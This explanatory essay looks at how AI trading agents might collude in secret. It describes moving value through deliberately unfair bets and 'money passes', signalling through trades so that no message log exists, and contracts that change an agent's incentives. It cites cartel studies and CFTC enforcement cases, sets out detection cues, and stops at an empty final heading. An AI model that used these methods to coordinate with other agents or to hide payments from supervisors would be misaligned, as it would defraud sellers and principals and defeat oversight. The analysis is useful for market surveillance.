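# Financial instruments as covert coordination channels between AI agents

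## Trading agents, financial contracts and collusion: the background

Firms and individuals have begun to let AI agents buy supplies, negotiate terms and trade in financial markets for them. AI agents are software systems that choose and carry out actions with little human direction. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. Agents working for rival principals are supposed to compete, but in principle they could collude, that is, restrain competition to share a larger joint profit at others' expense. They could do this through trades and bets that look ordinary.

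In an invented example, a mine auctions a year's supply of a metal, and two manufacturers each send an agent to bid. The supply is worth $100,000 to firm A and $96,000 to firm B, and the mine will not sell below $80,000. If the agents compete, B's agent drops out near $96,000 and A's agent wins at about that price, so A gains about $4,000. If B's agent stays away, A pays $80,000 and gains $20,000, with the extra $16,000 coming from the mine's revenue.

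B's agent has no reason to give that money away, so suppose the two agents agree on a share of $8,000. A bank transfer between rivals a week after an auction would be hard to explain. A's agent therefore sells B's agent 80,000 contracts, each paying $1 if next month is wetter than average, at 40 cents apiece when other traders pay 50 cents. If 50 cents is the fair price, B gains 10 cents a contract on average, or $8,000. B will actually gain $48,000 or lose $32,000, so the trade is an imprecise way to pay $8,000, but anyone looking at this trade alone would see two parties who disagree about the weather.

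### Message, payment and incentive

The bet in the example carries a payment. Economists use the term "side payment" for value that one colluder gives another in return for cooperation. A side payment made to look like an ordinary trade or bet is a disguised transfer.

A trade can also carry a message. Before the auction, the agents had to settle which of them would yield. They could have written to each other, but written messages leave a log that a supervisor can read. If both already understood that buying some unusual number of contracts meant "this auction is yours", one could tell the other by making that purchase. Computer scientists call this a covert channel, a means of communication that uses something not meant to carry messages. The trade can be tiny and need not profit either side.

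The remaining use is to change which outcome a party prefers. Suppose that before the auction B's agent holds a contract under which A pays B 50 cents for every dollar by which the auction price falls short of $96,000. The contract pays $8,000 if B's agent stays out and the price is $80,000, but nothing if B's agent bids the price up to $96,000. B's agent now does best by staying out, and no longer has to rely on A's agent to return the favour later. People have done something similar. The US Department of Justice brought a case over a swap that gave KeySpan, a New York electricity producer, a financial stake in a rival's sales.

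One trade can serve more than one of these purposes. When A's agent loses $8,000 on a bet, B's agent also learns that A's agent keeps its bargains. The uses are still worth separating because they leave different traces. An investigator who suspects payments can add up who lost money to whom. Those totals are little help in detecting a message, which may cost only a few cents to send. A contract that changes incentives may have an ordinary price, in which case the suspicious part is how its holder behaves in some other market.

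### The instruments

An order book is the list of offers to buy and sell that an exchange keeps for each security. If the highest bid for a share is $20.00 and the lowest offer is $20.04, a buyer who wants the share immediately pays $20.04. Electronic order books usually fill the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. This rule is called price-time priority (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*).

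A market maker stands ready both to buy and to sell an asset. If it buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.04, it earns 4 cents a share, which must cover its losses to traders who know more than it does. Software has done most of this work for years. Aldridge writes that high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s.

The other terms describe derivatives, contracts whose payout depends on a price or event. A baker worried about the cost of wheat can use any of them.

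- With a **future**, the baker agrees in March to buy 5,000 bushels in September at $6 a bushel. If wheat costs $7 in September the baker is $5,000 better off than without the contract, and if it costs $5 the baker is $5,000 worse off.
- With an **option**, the baker pays perhaps 20 cents a bushel, $1,000 in all, for the right to buy at $6. If wheat turns out cheaper, the baker lets the option lapse and has lost only the $1,000.
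- With a **swap**, two parties exchange payments, often a fixed price against a market price. Each month the baker owes a bank $6 a bushel on 5,000 bushels and the bank owes the baker that month's market price. They settle only the difference, so at a market price of $7 the bank sends $5,000. No wheat changes hands.
- With an **event contract**, the baker collects a fixed sum if a stated event happens, say $1 if the harvest falls below some figure. If buyers put the chance at about 30%, the contract will cost about 30 cents.

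Event contracts, which trade on exchanges known as prediction markets, are the newest of these to reach a mass public. A letter from the office of Rep. Sean Casten, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, cites contracts on where the S&P 500 share index will close at the end of 2026 and what price Apple's shares will hit in July. In *Casten Urges SEC Oversight of Prediction Markets* (2026), Casten and other House Democrats acknowledged that such contracts can help businesses offset risks, but warned that without safeguards they can be "highly susceptible to manipulation and insider trading".

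### Choosing a counterparty

It is hard to pass value to a particular trader on an exchange, because anyone there can fill an order. If A's agent offers its weather contracts at 40 cents while other buyers are bidding 50, those buyers will take them, probably within a fraction of a second, and B's agent will get few or none. The transfer fails unless so few people trade the contract that nobody else is watching.

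In over-the-counter trading, the parties choose each other. They may negotiate directly, or one may send a request for quote, which asks several dealers for a price, and then pick a dealer. Aldridge's survey places these bilateral dealer markets at the opaque end of market designs, because their prices come from search and bargaining and there is no public book to compare them with. It lists negotiation between software agents among their modern descendants. These markets appeal to colluders because value reaches the intended party, but each side's records name the other, so an investigator who obtains them can see who dealt with whom.

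### Collusion, herding and cooperation

Collusion is explicit when rivals agree to it, whether in person or through coded trades, and tacit when it is sustained only by how each party reacts to the others. For example, two petrol stations on the same road can both keep prices high for years without communicating, because each owner has learned that the other will match a morning price cut by the afternoon. Cutting the price to take the other's customers is deviation, or cheating. The matching cut is enforcement, because it makes cheating unprofitable. Researchers have seen trading algorithms settle into similar patterns in simulated markets where they had no channel for messages.

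Herding can look like collusion from outside, but herding agents act alike without seeking any joint gain. Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of the House, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that agents that learned from similar data, or respond similarly to the same signals, may produce correlated trades. These trades may increase volatility or amplify market stress. If a thousand agents all sell on the same headline, they may do real damage to the market and lose money themselves.

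One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an agent would act the same way if it expected neither reward nor retaliation from its rivals. A herding agent would still sell, because it is reacting to the headline. B's agent in the auction would bid, because the $8,000 it expects is its only reason for giving up a contract its firm wants. The test is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what an agent expected, and two copies of one model might bid timidly against each other for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

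Discussions of trading agents often conflate communication, herding and collusion. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a hypothetical in which agents confer with one another and then move en masse into or out of an asset. These agents are communicating and herding, but they are colluding only if they also hold back from competing with each other and gain at someone else's expense.

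Much cooperation between rivals is legitimate. Banks share a loan too large for one bank, and two builders may tender together, under both their names, for a bridge that neither could build alone. The futures contract in the baker's example is also cooperation, since a farmer who fears cheap wheat may be glad to take the other side. In these cases the parties create something of value or share a risk, and the customer usually knows who is involved. A's and B's agents created nothing. The $16,000 they divided came from the mine, which believed it was selling to competing bidders.

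### How far AI agents trade on their own

Whether any of this is a present concern depends partly on how much trading AI agents do. Automated trading is old. Aldridge describes electronic order books as the first wave of automation and high-frequency trading as the second. In the third wave, which is still under way, agents built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) find what a customer needs, bargain over the terms and make the payment, while people do little or nothing. The purchasing agents in the example belong to this third wave.

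Some LLM agents already trade with real money, and they differ from older trading programs in ways that matter to supervisors. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, point out that supervisors of conventional algorithms could assume that the logic behind a decision was written down, that the firm's books recorded the state of the system, and that the same inputs would give the same result. An LLM agent gives a free-text rationale that may misstate why it acted, keeps memories that shape later orders, and may decide differently on identical inputs.

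The most visible growth has been among retail investors. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public began rolling out its agents in the United States on 31 March 2026, followed by Robinhood on 27 May, the crypto exchange Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi late that month. At first, Robinhood's customers had to connect an outside agent. In late September, according to Roberts, the company offered all its roughly 29 million customers ready-made agents running on OpenAI or Anthropic models. Customers can tell an agent in plain English to buy $200 of Ford stock, or have it look for opportunities overnight. The agent trades from a dedicated account, and customers can cap the size of its trades or require their approval for each one.

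By then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times a day per account, so the figure may well include requests for data as well as completed trades. Robinhood's management told investors in October that agentic accounts held over $250 million, compared with nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the total, and no more than about $1,700 for each of September's accounts. An account of that size can barely move the price of a widely traded share, and its owner has little to offer a rival in return for holding back.

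Lawmakers have concentrated on protecting these customers. In their letter of 23 June 2026, Foster, Sherman and five colleagues asked the SEC 13 questions. They noted that brokers' disclosures disclaim any control or supervision of the agents, and asked what duties this leaves brokers and AI developers. They also asked whether the SEC requires limits on funding or order size, and whether it has studied the risk that similar agents might herd or manipulate markets. None of the questions deals specifically with agents that collude with or pay one another. The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata could find no public reply on 13 August.

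Professional firms have more money at stake and have handed less of their decision-making to AI. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports that 55% of the 131 asset managers surveyed by the consultancy Mercer in February and March 2026 had built AI into at least one investment process, but only 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous investment recommendations or trades. Little had changed by late November. Nearly half of the firms in a survey covered by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, had generative AI in production, though with limited autonomy. Human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while.

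Traders have a stake in that forecast, and some of their employers take a different view. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a markets executive wonders whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Across finance, 81% of industry respondents to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) expect firms to have meaningfully achieved agentic AI by 2030. That figure covers every use of agents, and most current deployment is in internal operations.

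Rules for supervising trading agents are still at an early stage. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on the risks of relying on models, but the new guidance does not cover agentic AI, Ren and colleagues note. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that people cannot realistically review each action at the speed of agentic trading, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. The Bank is considering kill switches, which shut an agent off, and circuit breakers, which halt trading. These measures suit an agent that is visibly misbehaving, but would probably not stop one from placing a modest bet on the weather at 40 cents.

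## Why colluders need a way to pay each other

Many cartels have made payments between members, even though rivals can collude without them and each payment is one more thing for an investigator to find. Without payments, colluders often cannot agree on who should win, and they have little to offer a member that has lost sales through no fault of its own. Nearly all the evidence of such payments comes from cartels run by people. For AI agents, there are so far only theorems and small simulations.

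### One item, two bidders

McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, showed that an auction cartel whose members cannot make side payments, which they called a weak cartel, can do no better than have its members submit identical bids, so the winner is random. Members of a strong cartel can make side payments and keep new bidders out, and the cartel in effect auctions the item again among them.

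Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 6, and the seller's reserve price, the least it will accept, is 2. In an ascending auction the weaker bidder drops out at 6, so the stronger one wins at that price and gains 4. If both bid exactly 2 instead, the seller has to pick a winner at random. The winner is equally likely to gain 8 or 4, an average of 6 for the pair. If only the stronger bidder bids, it gains 8 and can pay its partner part of that.

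| Arrangement | Bidder with value 10 gains | Bidder with value 6 gains | Joint gain | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Identical bids, random winner (average) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Stronger bidder alone, paying its partner 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The random draw wastes 2 on average, because half the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less. It also gives the stronger bidder no reason to join, since an even chance of gaining 8 is worth 4, the same as it would earn by competing.

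The pair would do better to send only the stronger bidder, but each knows only its own value. If claiming to be the stronger costs nothing, both will claim it. Charging for the claim solves this problem. Pesendorfer (2000), in *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions*, describes a version in which the members first bid among themselves for the right to be the cartel's only bidder, and the losers share the winning bid. Suppose the right costs 3 and the item, which then sells for 2, is worth 10 to the stronger bidder and 6 to the weaker. The weaker bidder would make only 1 by winning the right, so it does better to lose and collect 3. The stronger bidder makes 5 by winning and would get only 3 by losing. The right goes to the stronger bidder at any price between 2 and 4.

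A ring also has to stop its members from breaking their agreement, and how hard that is depends on the type of auction. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, found that a ring with no control over its members' bids can eliminate competition among them at second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, but not at first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. In the example, the stronger bidder can safely bid 10 under second-price rules and pay only 2 if its partner stays out. A partner who cheats would have to bid more than 10 to win an item it values at 6. Under first-price rules, the stronger bidder has to bid close to 2 to get the full gain, so the partner can win the item by bidding slightly more.

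### Trading favours instead

McAfee and McMillan's weak cartel does so badly partly because it has only one item to divide. With more items, a member who lets another win one contract can be compensated by winning a different one.

Pesendorfer studied dairies that rigged bids to supply milk to schools in Florida and Texas during the 1980s. All the accused firms in both states pleaded guilty. The Florida cartel paid members for not bidding or for submitting bids meant to lose, while there is no legal evidence of payments in Texas. Market shares swung widely in Florida but hardly moved in Texas, because a cartel that can pay its members doesn't have to find contracts for each of them every year.

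The Texas dairies may have lost little by not paying each other, because Texas schools awarded many contracts, 136 a year. A cartel could ask each dairy to rank all the contracts in order of preference, then give each contract to the dairy that ranked it highest. No dairy could claim to be the best supplier everywhere, because moving one contract up its list pushes another down. Pesendorfer proved that as the number of contracts grows, the profit per contract under this scheme approaches the most that any cartel could earn. However, the proof assumes that a dairy's costs on different contracts are unrelated. If a dairy can supply every contract equally cheaply, its ranking gives the cartel no information about its costs, and the cartel is left choosing winners at random.

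Firms can also trade favours over time. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 1999) models firms whose costs change from period to period, with each firm knowing only its own. A firm with high costs gives up sales now and can expect a larger market share later. If costs take only a few distinct levels and the firms are patient enough, they can earn as much as a cartel that knew every firm's costs. They repay favours in periods when their costs are equal, because shifting sales between them then doesn't raise the total cost of production.

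The bidders with values of 10 and 6 could do something similar. By admitting that its value is only 6, the weaker bidder gives up an even chance of gaining 4, which is worth 2. Suppose that next month both value the item at 10. They would normally toss a coin for a gain of 8, but this time the bidder that admitted the lower value gets the item outright. It gains 4 more than it would expect from the coin toss, and its partner expects 4 less. If such months come often enough, bidders do better by reporting their values honestly, even without payments between them.

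This is a serious objection to the idea that colluders need payments, but it weakens when one firm's advantage lasts. If the same bidder has the higher value every month, it can repay a favour only by staying out of an auction worth 8 to itself so that its partner can gain 4, whereas paying its partner 4 would cost it only 4. *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey, 2004) reports that when costs never change, patient firms typically do best to charge one price and split the market equally whatever their costs, which is much like the weak cartel's coin toss. If costs change between two levels, the firms can still earn the maximum if they are patient relative to how long each level lasts.

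Trading favours also depends on the agents dealing with each other again. Two purchasing agents that meet once, or whose firms may replace them before a favour is returned, have more use for immediate payment than two agents that will bid against each other every day for years.

### Reporting sales and settling up

Bidders at an auction can usually at least find out who won. But many industrial goods are sold through private negotiation, so a cartel member sees neither its rivals' prices nor their sales. If its own sales fall, it cannot tell whether another member cheated or demand was weak.

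*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how two cartels of the early 1990s made members that sold too much compensate the others. Five companies made most of the world's lysine, an additive for animal feed, and each had a yearly sales quota. They phoned or mailed their monthly sales to a manager at Ajinomoto, one of the five, who compiled a scorecard for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. In the other cartel, five makers of citric acid, a food and drink additive, reported their sales to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche and had Swiss auditors check the figures. A company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from those that had sold less than theirs. In November 1991, the cartel decided that Haarmann & Reimer had to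 buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland (ADM).

It is puzzling that any firm reported honestly, since a lower figure meant a smaller bill. Some firms did underreport. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and an internal memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." Yet both cartels largely kept to their plans until 1995.

In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, each firm privately sets a price, learns its own sales, reports them, and pays the other members a fixed sum for every unit it reports. With two firms and a payment of $1 a unit, a firm that takes a sale from its partner pays $1 and loses the $1 it would have received, so the sale costs it $2 on top of the cost of production. With *n* firms and a payment of *z*, the extra cost is *z* × *n*/(*n* − 1). Each firm then prices as if its costs were that much higher, so undercutting is no longer attractive, and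 a larger payment supports a higher price.

Under-reporting by one unit would still save a firm $1. In the model, the lower the total of all the reports, the more likely the cartel is to collapse into ordinary competition. This deters under-reporting without anyone needing to know who lied. A firm that under-reports saves a little today but slightly raises the chance of losing all its future cartel profits, which isn't worthwhile for a patient firm. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because a total larger than the market could have bought also puts the cartel at risk.

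A real slump also produces low reports, so this deterrent can break up a cartel whose members were all honest. The scheme therefore works only if demand is fairly steady. In the simplest version, average demand divided by the gap between maximum and average demand must exceed the number of firms minus one. If every level of demand between a floor and a ceiling is equally likely, three firms can sustain the scheme as long as the ceiling is less than three times the floor. With four firms, the ceiling must be less than twice the floor, and with five, the number in each of these cartels, less than about 1.7 times. The two economists think commodity markets often meet this condition, because most swings in demand are predictable and firms can allow for them.

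The records document the model's quotas, reports and compensation in at least half a dozen other industries, but rarely mention any understanding about what would make a cartel collapse. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that members took the threat of collapse for granted. Harrington (2006) also warns in *How Do Cartels Operate?* that cartels known from prosecutions may be the less effective ones, and that the case files mostly give the prosecutor's side.

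### Paying through purchases

When cartels could operate openly, they paid in cash. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid $4 a ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short drew $2 a ton from it. Today such a payment would be evidence of a crime. Leslie (2018), in *Balancing the Conspiracy's Books*, argues that modern cartels prefer sales between competitors because cash leaves a paper trail and is hard to explain, whereas a purchase looks like business. A purchase also gives rivals an excuse to meet and discuss prices.

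A purchase transfers value to the seller whenever the price exceeds the cost of production. The lysine producers agreed to charge $1.20 a pound by the end of 1992. If a pound cost 80 cents to make (an invented figure), a company that bought from a rival at the cartel price, when it could have made its own, gave that rival 40 cents per pound. In the vitamins cartel, the seller transferred value to the buyer. Members that had oversold supplied vitamins at cost to members that had undersold, who resold them at the cartel price. Colluders can also transfer value through a financial trade, without shipping any goods.

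Such payments also helped prevent conflict among the cartel's members. Haarmann & Reimer disliked having to buy from ADM, and an executive of Hoffmann-La Roche warned that refusing would undermine the trust the cartel depended on.

Honest competitors buy from each other too, for instance when a plant breaks down or when a rival's factory is closer to the customer. Leslie lists circumstances that make a sale more suspicious:

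- The buyer already has stock or idle capacity and could have supplied itself.
- The companies have been reporting their sales to each other.
- Market shares are stable, or the purchase restores them after one company has pulled ahead.
- The price is well above or below the market price.
- The companies have no believable reason for the sale apart from collusion.

Courts disagree about how much weight such sales deserve. In *Valspar* (2017), a US appeals court heard a case about makers of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, who had raised prices in parallel 31 times in ten years and had sold pigment to one another, sometimes below the market price. The court ruled two to one for DuPont, one of the producers. The majority thought the sales too small to shift market shares much, noted that Hurricane Katrina had knocked out a DuPont plant, and accepted that some sales were part of a patent-licensing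 deal. Leslie objects that the judges looked only at the buyer's motives, since a rival with spare pigment could have gone after DuPont's customers while DuPont was short.

That objection has some force, but a company may reasonably prefer a certain sale today to an expensive campaign for customers who might go back to DuPont once its plant reopens. Leslie's examples also come mostly from proven or suspected cartels, so they don't show how often honest firms make such sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz observe that sales between producers were common in the lysine and citric acid industries even under competition, which is why the cartels' transfers aroused no suspicion. A single purchase therefore proves little, but a series of purchases is much harder to explain innocently if the buyer has idle capacity and the purchases repeatedly bring each company back to the same market share.

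### Learning agents that can pay each other

In a few studies, researchers have let software agents pay or bind each other openly. The agents don't have to disguise what they are doing, so these studies show what payments alone would do.

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) analyses agents that play the same game many times and learn to do about as well as if they had always taken the single best action. Before play starts, each agent's user decides how much the agent will pay the others after each possible outcome. The agents learn only how to act under those payments.

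One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Without payments, the agents learn to defect and earn 1/3 each. If one user offers the other agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever it cooperates, that agent learns to cooperate. The paying user's agent keeps defecting and earns about 1 2/3 after the payment, while the other agent earns slightly more than 1/3, so their combined earnings rise from 2/3 to 2.

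The same freedom to pay cuts the seller's revenue to zero in a model of a second-price auction with no reserve price. The user with the highest value has its agent pay the others a tiny sum for bidding zero, and commits the agent to a very large payment if it bids anything but its true value. If the values are 10 and 6, the stronger agent always bids 10. The weaker agent can't win at a profit, so even a cent makes zero its best bid. Once the agents have learned to bid this way, the stronger one wins and pays the seller nothing.

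First-price auctions are only slightly less vulnerable to such payments. With the same two values, the stronger bidder's best simple offer is to pay 3 whenever the weaker one bids zero. Under the formulas of Kolumbus and colleagues, the stronger bidder then averages 4.9 a round instead of 4, and the weaker one 3 instead of nothing. The seller's average revenue drops from 6 to about 1.2. The bidders together gain about 0.9 less than the seller loses, because the item sometimes goes to the weaker bidder, who values it less. This loss in total value never exceeds about 9% of the item's value to the stronger bidder. In the researchers' simulated runs of 100,000 auctions, the bids closely matched the theory.

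These results show what users would have reason to do if nothing stopped them. The results assume that users know each other's values, that payments can depend on the exact bids, and that the payment rules stay fixed long enough for the agents to learn. Real markets only partly meet those conditions, though Kolumbus and colleagues point out that trading bots on blockchains already pay to have their transactions carried out first.

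In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) gave agents contracts that promise moves instead of money. In their game, Gifting, three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player must give one of its chips to another player or discard it. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a prize of 1, split in a tie. Two players who exchange chips can beat the third and take 1/2 each. Ordinary learning agents never managed this because each risked giving away a chip and getting nothing back. All three learned to discard their chips instead, and got 1/3 each.

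The researchers then let the agents propose deals of the form "I will do this if you do that". When two agents made matching proposals, the game forced both to comply. When only two of the three agents could make these contracts, they learned to ally consistently and left the third with nothing. When all three could, they competed to be in the winning pair. Alliances also formed when the game only fined agents for breaking a contract. In that version, the researchers had to push the agents to sign during training, because early on the agents mostly learned that contracts lead to fines.

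A device that gets two agents out of a prisoner's dilemma can therefore also build a cartel. Which one it does depends on where the gain comes from and whether those who lose by it have a say. Payments helped in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperation raised the total payoff and both affected players took part. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, payments in equilibrium leave neither player worse off, because a player who was losing by them could send the money back. A third player, or the seller in an auction, cannot undo payments between others this way. In Gifting the prize is fixed, so an alliance can gain only what the outsider loses.

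Efficiency alone is a poor guide to whether payments between bidders are harmful. The strong cartel with values of 10 and 6 gives the item to the same bidder as honest competition would, and wastes less than the weak cartel, but the seller still loses 4. An agent trained only to increase its own payoff has no reason to distinguish money for helping a partner from money for not bidding, so it will learn to accept both in the same way.

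## Passing money through trades and unfair bets

The agents in those studies paid each other openly. Human traders have hidden payments in ordinary-looking trades, either by losing money to the recipient on purpose or by generating fees for them. Regulators have documented several such schemes, but most of the accused settled or did not defend themselves, so the facts come more from regulators' findings than from trials. None of the schemes involved paying a rival to stop competing, although in one, traders paid brokers for helping to rig an interest rate.

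### The money pass

In a money pass, one trader deliberately loses money to another. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, described the usual method in its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2015). The payer buys contracts from the recipient at a high price and sells the same number back at a low one. If the payer buys *q* units at price *H* and sells them back at price *L*, it loses *q* × (*H* − *L*) and the recipient gains that amount. Both end with no position, so later price changes don't affect them. The payer can also sell low first and then buy back high.

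The complaint concerned trading on OneChicago, an electronic exchange for single stock futures, which are contracts to deliver 100 shares of one company at a later date. Matthew Marcus, the president of Tech Power, a small Californian technology company, had a trading account in the company's name. He could also trade for MetroWest, a Vancouver law firm, because its owner, John Briner, had given him the password to its account. Neither account had traded on OneChicago before 28 January 2014. The *Order for Final Judgment by Default, Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes what happened next.

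At 12:46:19 pm that day, Marcus entered an order for Tech Power to buy one contract at $24.97 a share. Ten seconds later he entered an order for MetroWest to sell one at the same price, and the exchange matched the two. Thirty-six minutes after that he reversed the trade at $25.42. Tech Power gained 45 cents on each of 100 shares, or $45.

Over seven consecutive trading days, Marcus made 624 of these round trips (1,248 trades) and moved at least $390,000 from MetroWest to Tech Power. That averages about $625 a round trip, so most of the money must have moved in larger steps than the $45 example. The CFTC alleged that MetroWest lost money on every round trip, but the court found that it lost on "the vast majority".

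Some of this money may originally have been Marcus's. He was a MetroWest client and had arranged for about $1.2 million to go into the firm's client trust account, which later supplied the $500,000 in its trading account. In October 2013 the Law Society of British Columbia took custody of the firm's practice, but Briner kept control of the trading account. The court made no finding about why Marcus wanted to move the money. Marcus and Tech Power settled for a $250,000 penalty, and Marcus accepted a five-year trading ban, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Illinois Orders Matthew J. Marcus and His California Company* (2016). The court ordered Briner and MetroWest to pay $280,000.

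The case shows that a payment of this size can be made through an exchange. But Marcus controlled both accounts, so he had nothing to negotiate. Colluding agents working for different firms would first have to agree on a contract, a price and a time to trade.

### Why the market had to be quiet

Marcus used eight contracts that hardly anyone else traded. His trades between the two accounts made up about 98% of all trading in those contracts that week.

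One reason for choosing such contracts was to keep other traders from filling the orders. Tech Power's first order stood in the order book for ten seconds, and in a busy market someone else would probably have filled it.

Quiet markets also have wider gaps between the best bid and the best offer. On an order book, two accounts can normally trade with each other only at prices within the gap left by everyone else's orders, because a buyer who bids above the best offer gets that offer instead. Unless the market moves, the gap therefore limits how much each round trip can transfer. With a bid of $20.00 and an offer of $20.04, the recipient can gain at most 4 cents a share, or $4 on a contract for 100 shares. Moving $390,000 that way would take round trips in at least 97,500 contracts. If the gap were $1, 3,900 contracts would be enough.

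Low trading volume also makes the trades easy to notice, because the two accounts supply nearly all the activity in the contract. Marcus's trades set off alerts at OneChicago. On 7 February, two days after the last trade, the exchange asked the broker holding both accounts to freeze them.

### Unfair bets

A single bet can also carry money if its terms favour one side. Suppose A pays B an amount *x* if some event happens and receives *y* from B if it does not. If the event has probability *p*, B's average gain is

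*px* − (1 − *p*)*y*

In a fair bet, neither side gains on average. But suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and A pays B 120 if it happens and receives 80 from B if it doesn't. B then gains 60 − 40 = 20 on average, so A has in effect given B 20.

The payment is very imprecise, because B will either win 120 or lose 80. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is (*x* + *y*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), here 100, or five times the gift. The weather contracts that A's agent sold to B's agent after the metal auction were the same bet at 400 times the scale.

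Splitting the transfer into many small bets makes it more reliable. If A and B divide the weather trade into 100 equal bets on unrelated events, B's average gain is still $8,000, but the standard deviation falls from $40,000 to $4,000. The chance that B loses money overall drops from one half to just under 2%. However, A has then accepted poor odds from the same counterparty a hundred times, which is harder to explain as a difference of opinion than a single bet. Agents that deal with each other daily for years have time to make a hundred bets, but a pair that meets once would have to accept the risk or find some way to remove it.

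Whether a bet is unfair depends on the probability of the event, which nobody observes. If A pays 120 when the event happens and receives 80 when it doesn't, the bet is exactly fair at *p* = 0.4, so A can claim to have thought the event a little less likely than other people did. That claim is weak if a public market puts the chance at 50%, because A could have got better terms from a stranger. If the bet is private and nobody else is trading on the event, such as whether a particular ship will dock by Friday, an outsider may have no price to compare it with.

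### Removing the risk

A and B can make the payment certain by adding a second bet with the outcomes reversed, so that A pays 120 if the event does not happen and receives 80 if it does. Whether or not the event happens, B then wins 120 on one bet and loses 80 on the other, for a net gain of 40.

But using a pair of bets to remove the risk also means they can no longer be explained as a difference of opinion. The original bet is profitable for A only if the chance of the event is below 40%, and the reversed bet only if it is above 60%, so no honest bettor would believe both were profitable.

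The weather contracts work the same way. After buying 80,000 of them at 40 cents each for $32,000, B's agent could sell them all back to A's agent at 50 cents each for $40,000. B then has its $8,000 whatever the weather does. This is a money pass, which is a pair of offsetting bets on a price.

A gap between the two trades makes an innocent explanation more plausible, because prices and opinions change. An observer who saw only Marcus's first round trip might have thought that the futures had risen by nearly 2% in 36 minutes and that MetroWest had changed its mind. That explanation is hard to believe for several hundred round trips in seven days, nearly all of which favoured the same account.

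B could instead sell its contracts to other traders at 50 cents. B's record would then look like that of anyone who had spotted a bargain. A's record would still need explaining, since A sold for 40 cents what others were buying for 50. An investigator can therefore usually learn more from the losing side of a suspicious trade than from the winning side.

### A payer who never agreed

Marcus had the account holder's permission to trade, but Mark Miller, a broker in Illinois, used similar trades to take money from a customer, according to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* of July 2020. Miller had a power of attorney over the customer's account and also traded for accounts belonging to him and his relatives. Between 2014 and 2016, he made at least 45 round trips between the customer's account and the others, which cost the customer more than $100,000.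 He settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In one of these, on 26 January 2015, he offered ten US Treasury bond futures from a family account at 168.84375, the lowest offer in the market. Ten seconds later he bought them for Customer A. About three minutes after that, he bid 168.4375 for the family account and sold the customer's ten contracts into that bid. A full point on one contract is worth $1,000, so the difference of 0.40625 points on ten contracts cost the customer $4,062.50.

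Based on the CFTC's quotes, the gap between bid and offer accounts for about $1,700 of that loss, which is less than half. The rest came from a fall in the market between the two trades. If the market had risen by the same amount, the family account would have lost about $600. A money pass therefore carries some risk while the position is open, unless the two sides can choose their prices freely.

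Miller also placed almost 500 one-way trades between customer and family accounts, with no matching reversal. In October 2014, for example, he placed a bid from a family account for 15 Nasdaq index futures, below the two best bids in the market. He then sold 30 contracts from Customer A's account in a single order, which used up the better bids and filled the family's bid at the lower price. The family account bought cheaply but still bore the ordinary risk of holding the position.

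A third method needed no trade between the accounts. Miller reported some of the customer's winning trades as errors, sometimes hours later, once the result was clear, and had them moved to an account of his firm, Foremost Trading. Asked how he could tell which trades were errors, he replied, "That is up to me in my head." He took about $157,000 from the customer this way.

The CFTC ordered Miller and Foremost to repay $723,013. If that sum covers only these three methods, the one-way trades cost the customer around $460,000, several times as much as the textbook money passes did. The one-way trades would also have been harder to recognise, because each looked like a single sale by an impatient trader. But the CFTC found, in an order of the same title against Foremost, that the firm had never reviewed the trades in which Miller took both sides, and that any diligent review would have exposed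 them.

This was theft, since the payer had not agreed to pay. A side payment needs a willing payer, but with AI agents it may be unclear who that is. If A's agent deliberately loses $8,000 to B's agent without firm A's knowledge, firm A is in some ways in the customer's position, because an agent it trusted has given away its money. Unlike the customer, firm A comes out ahead overall, because it saved $16,000 at the auction.

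### Trades that pay a third person

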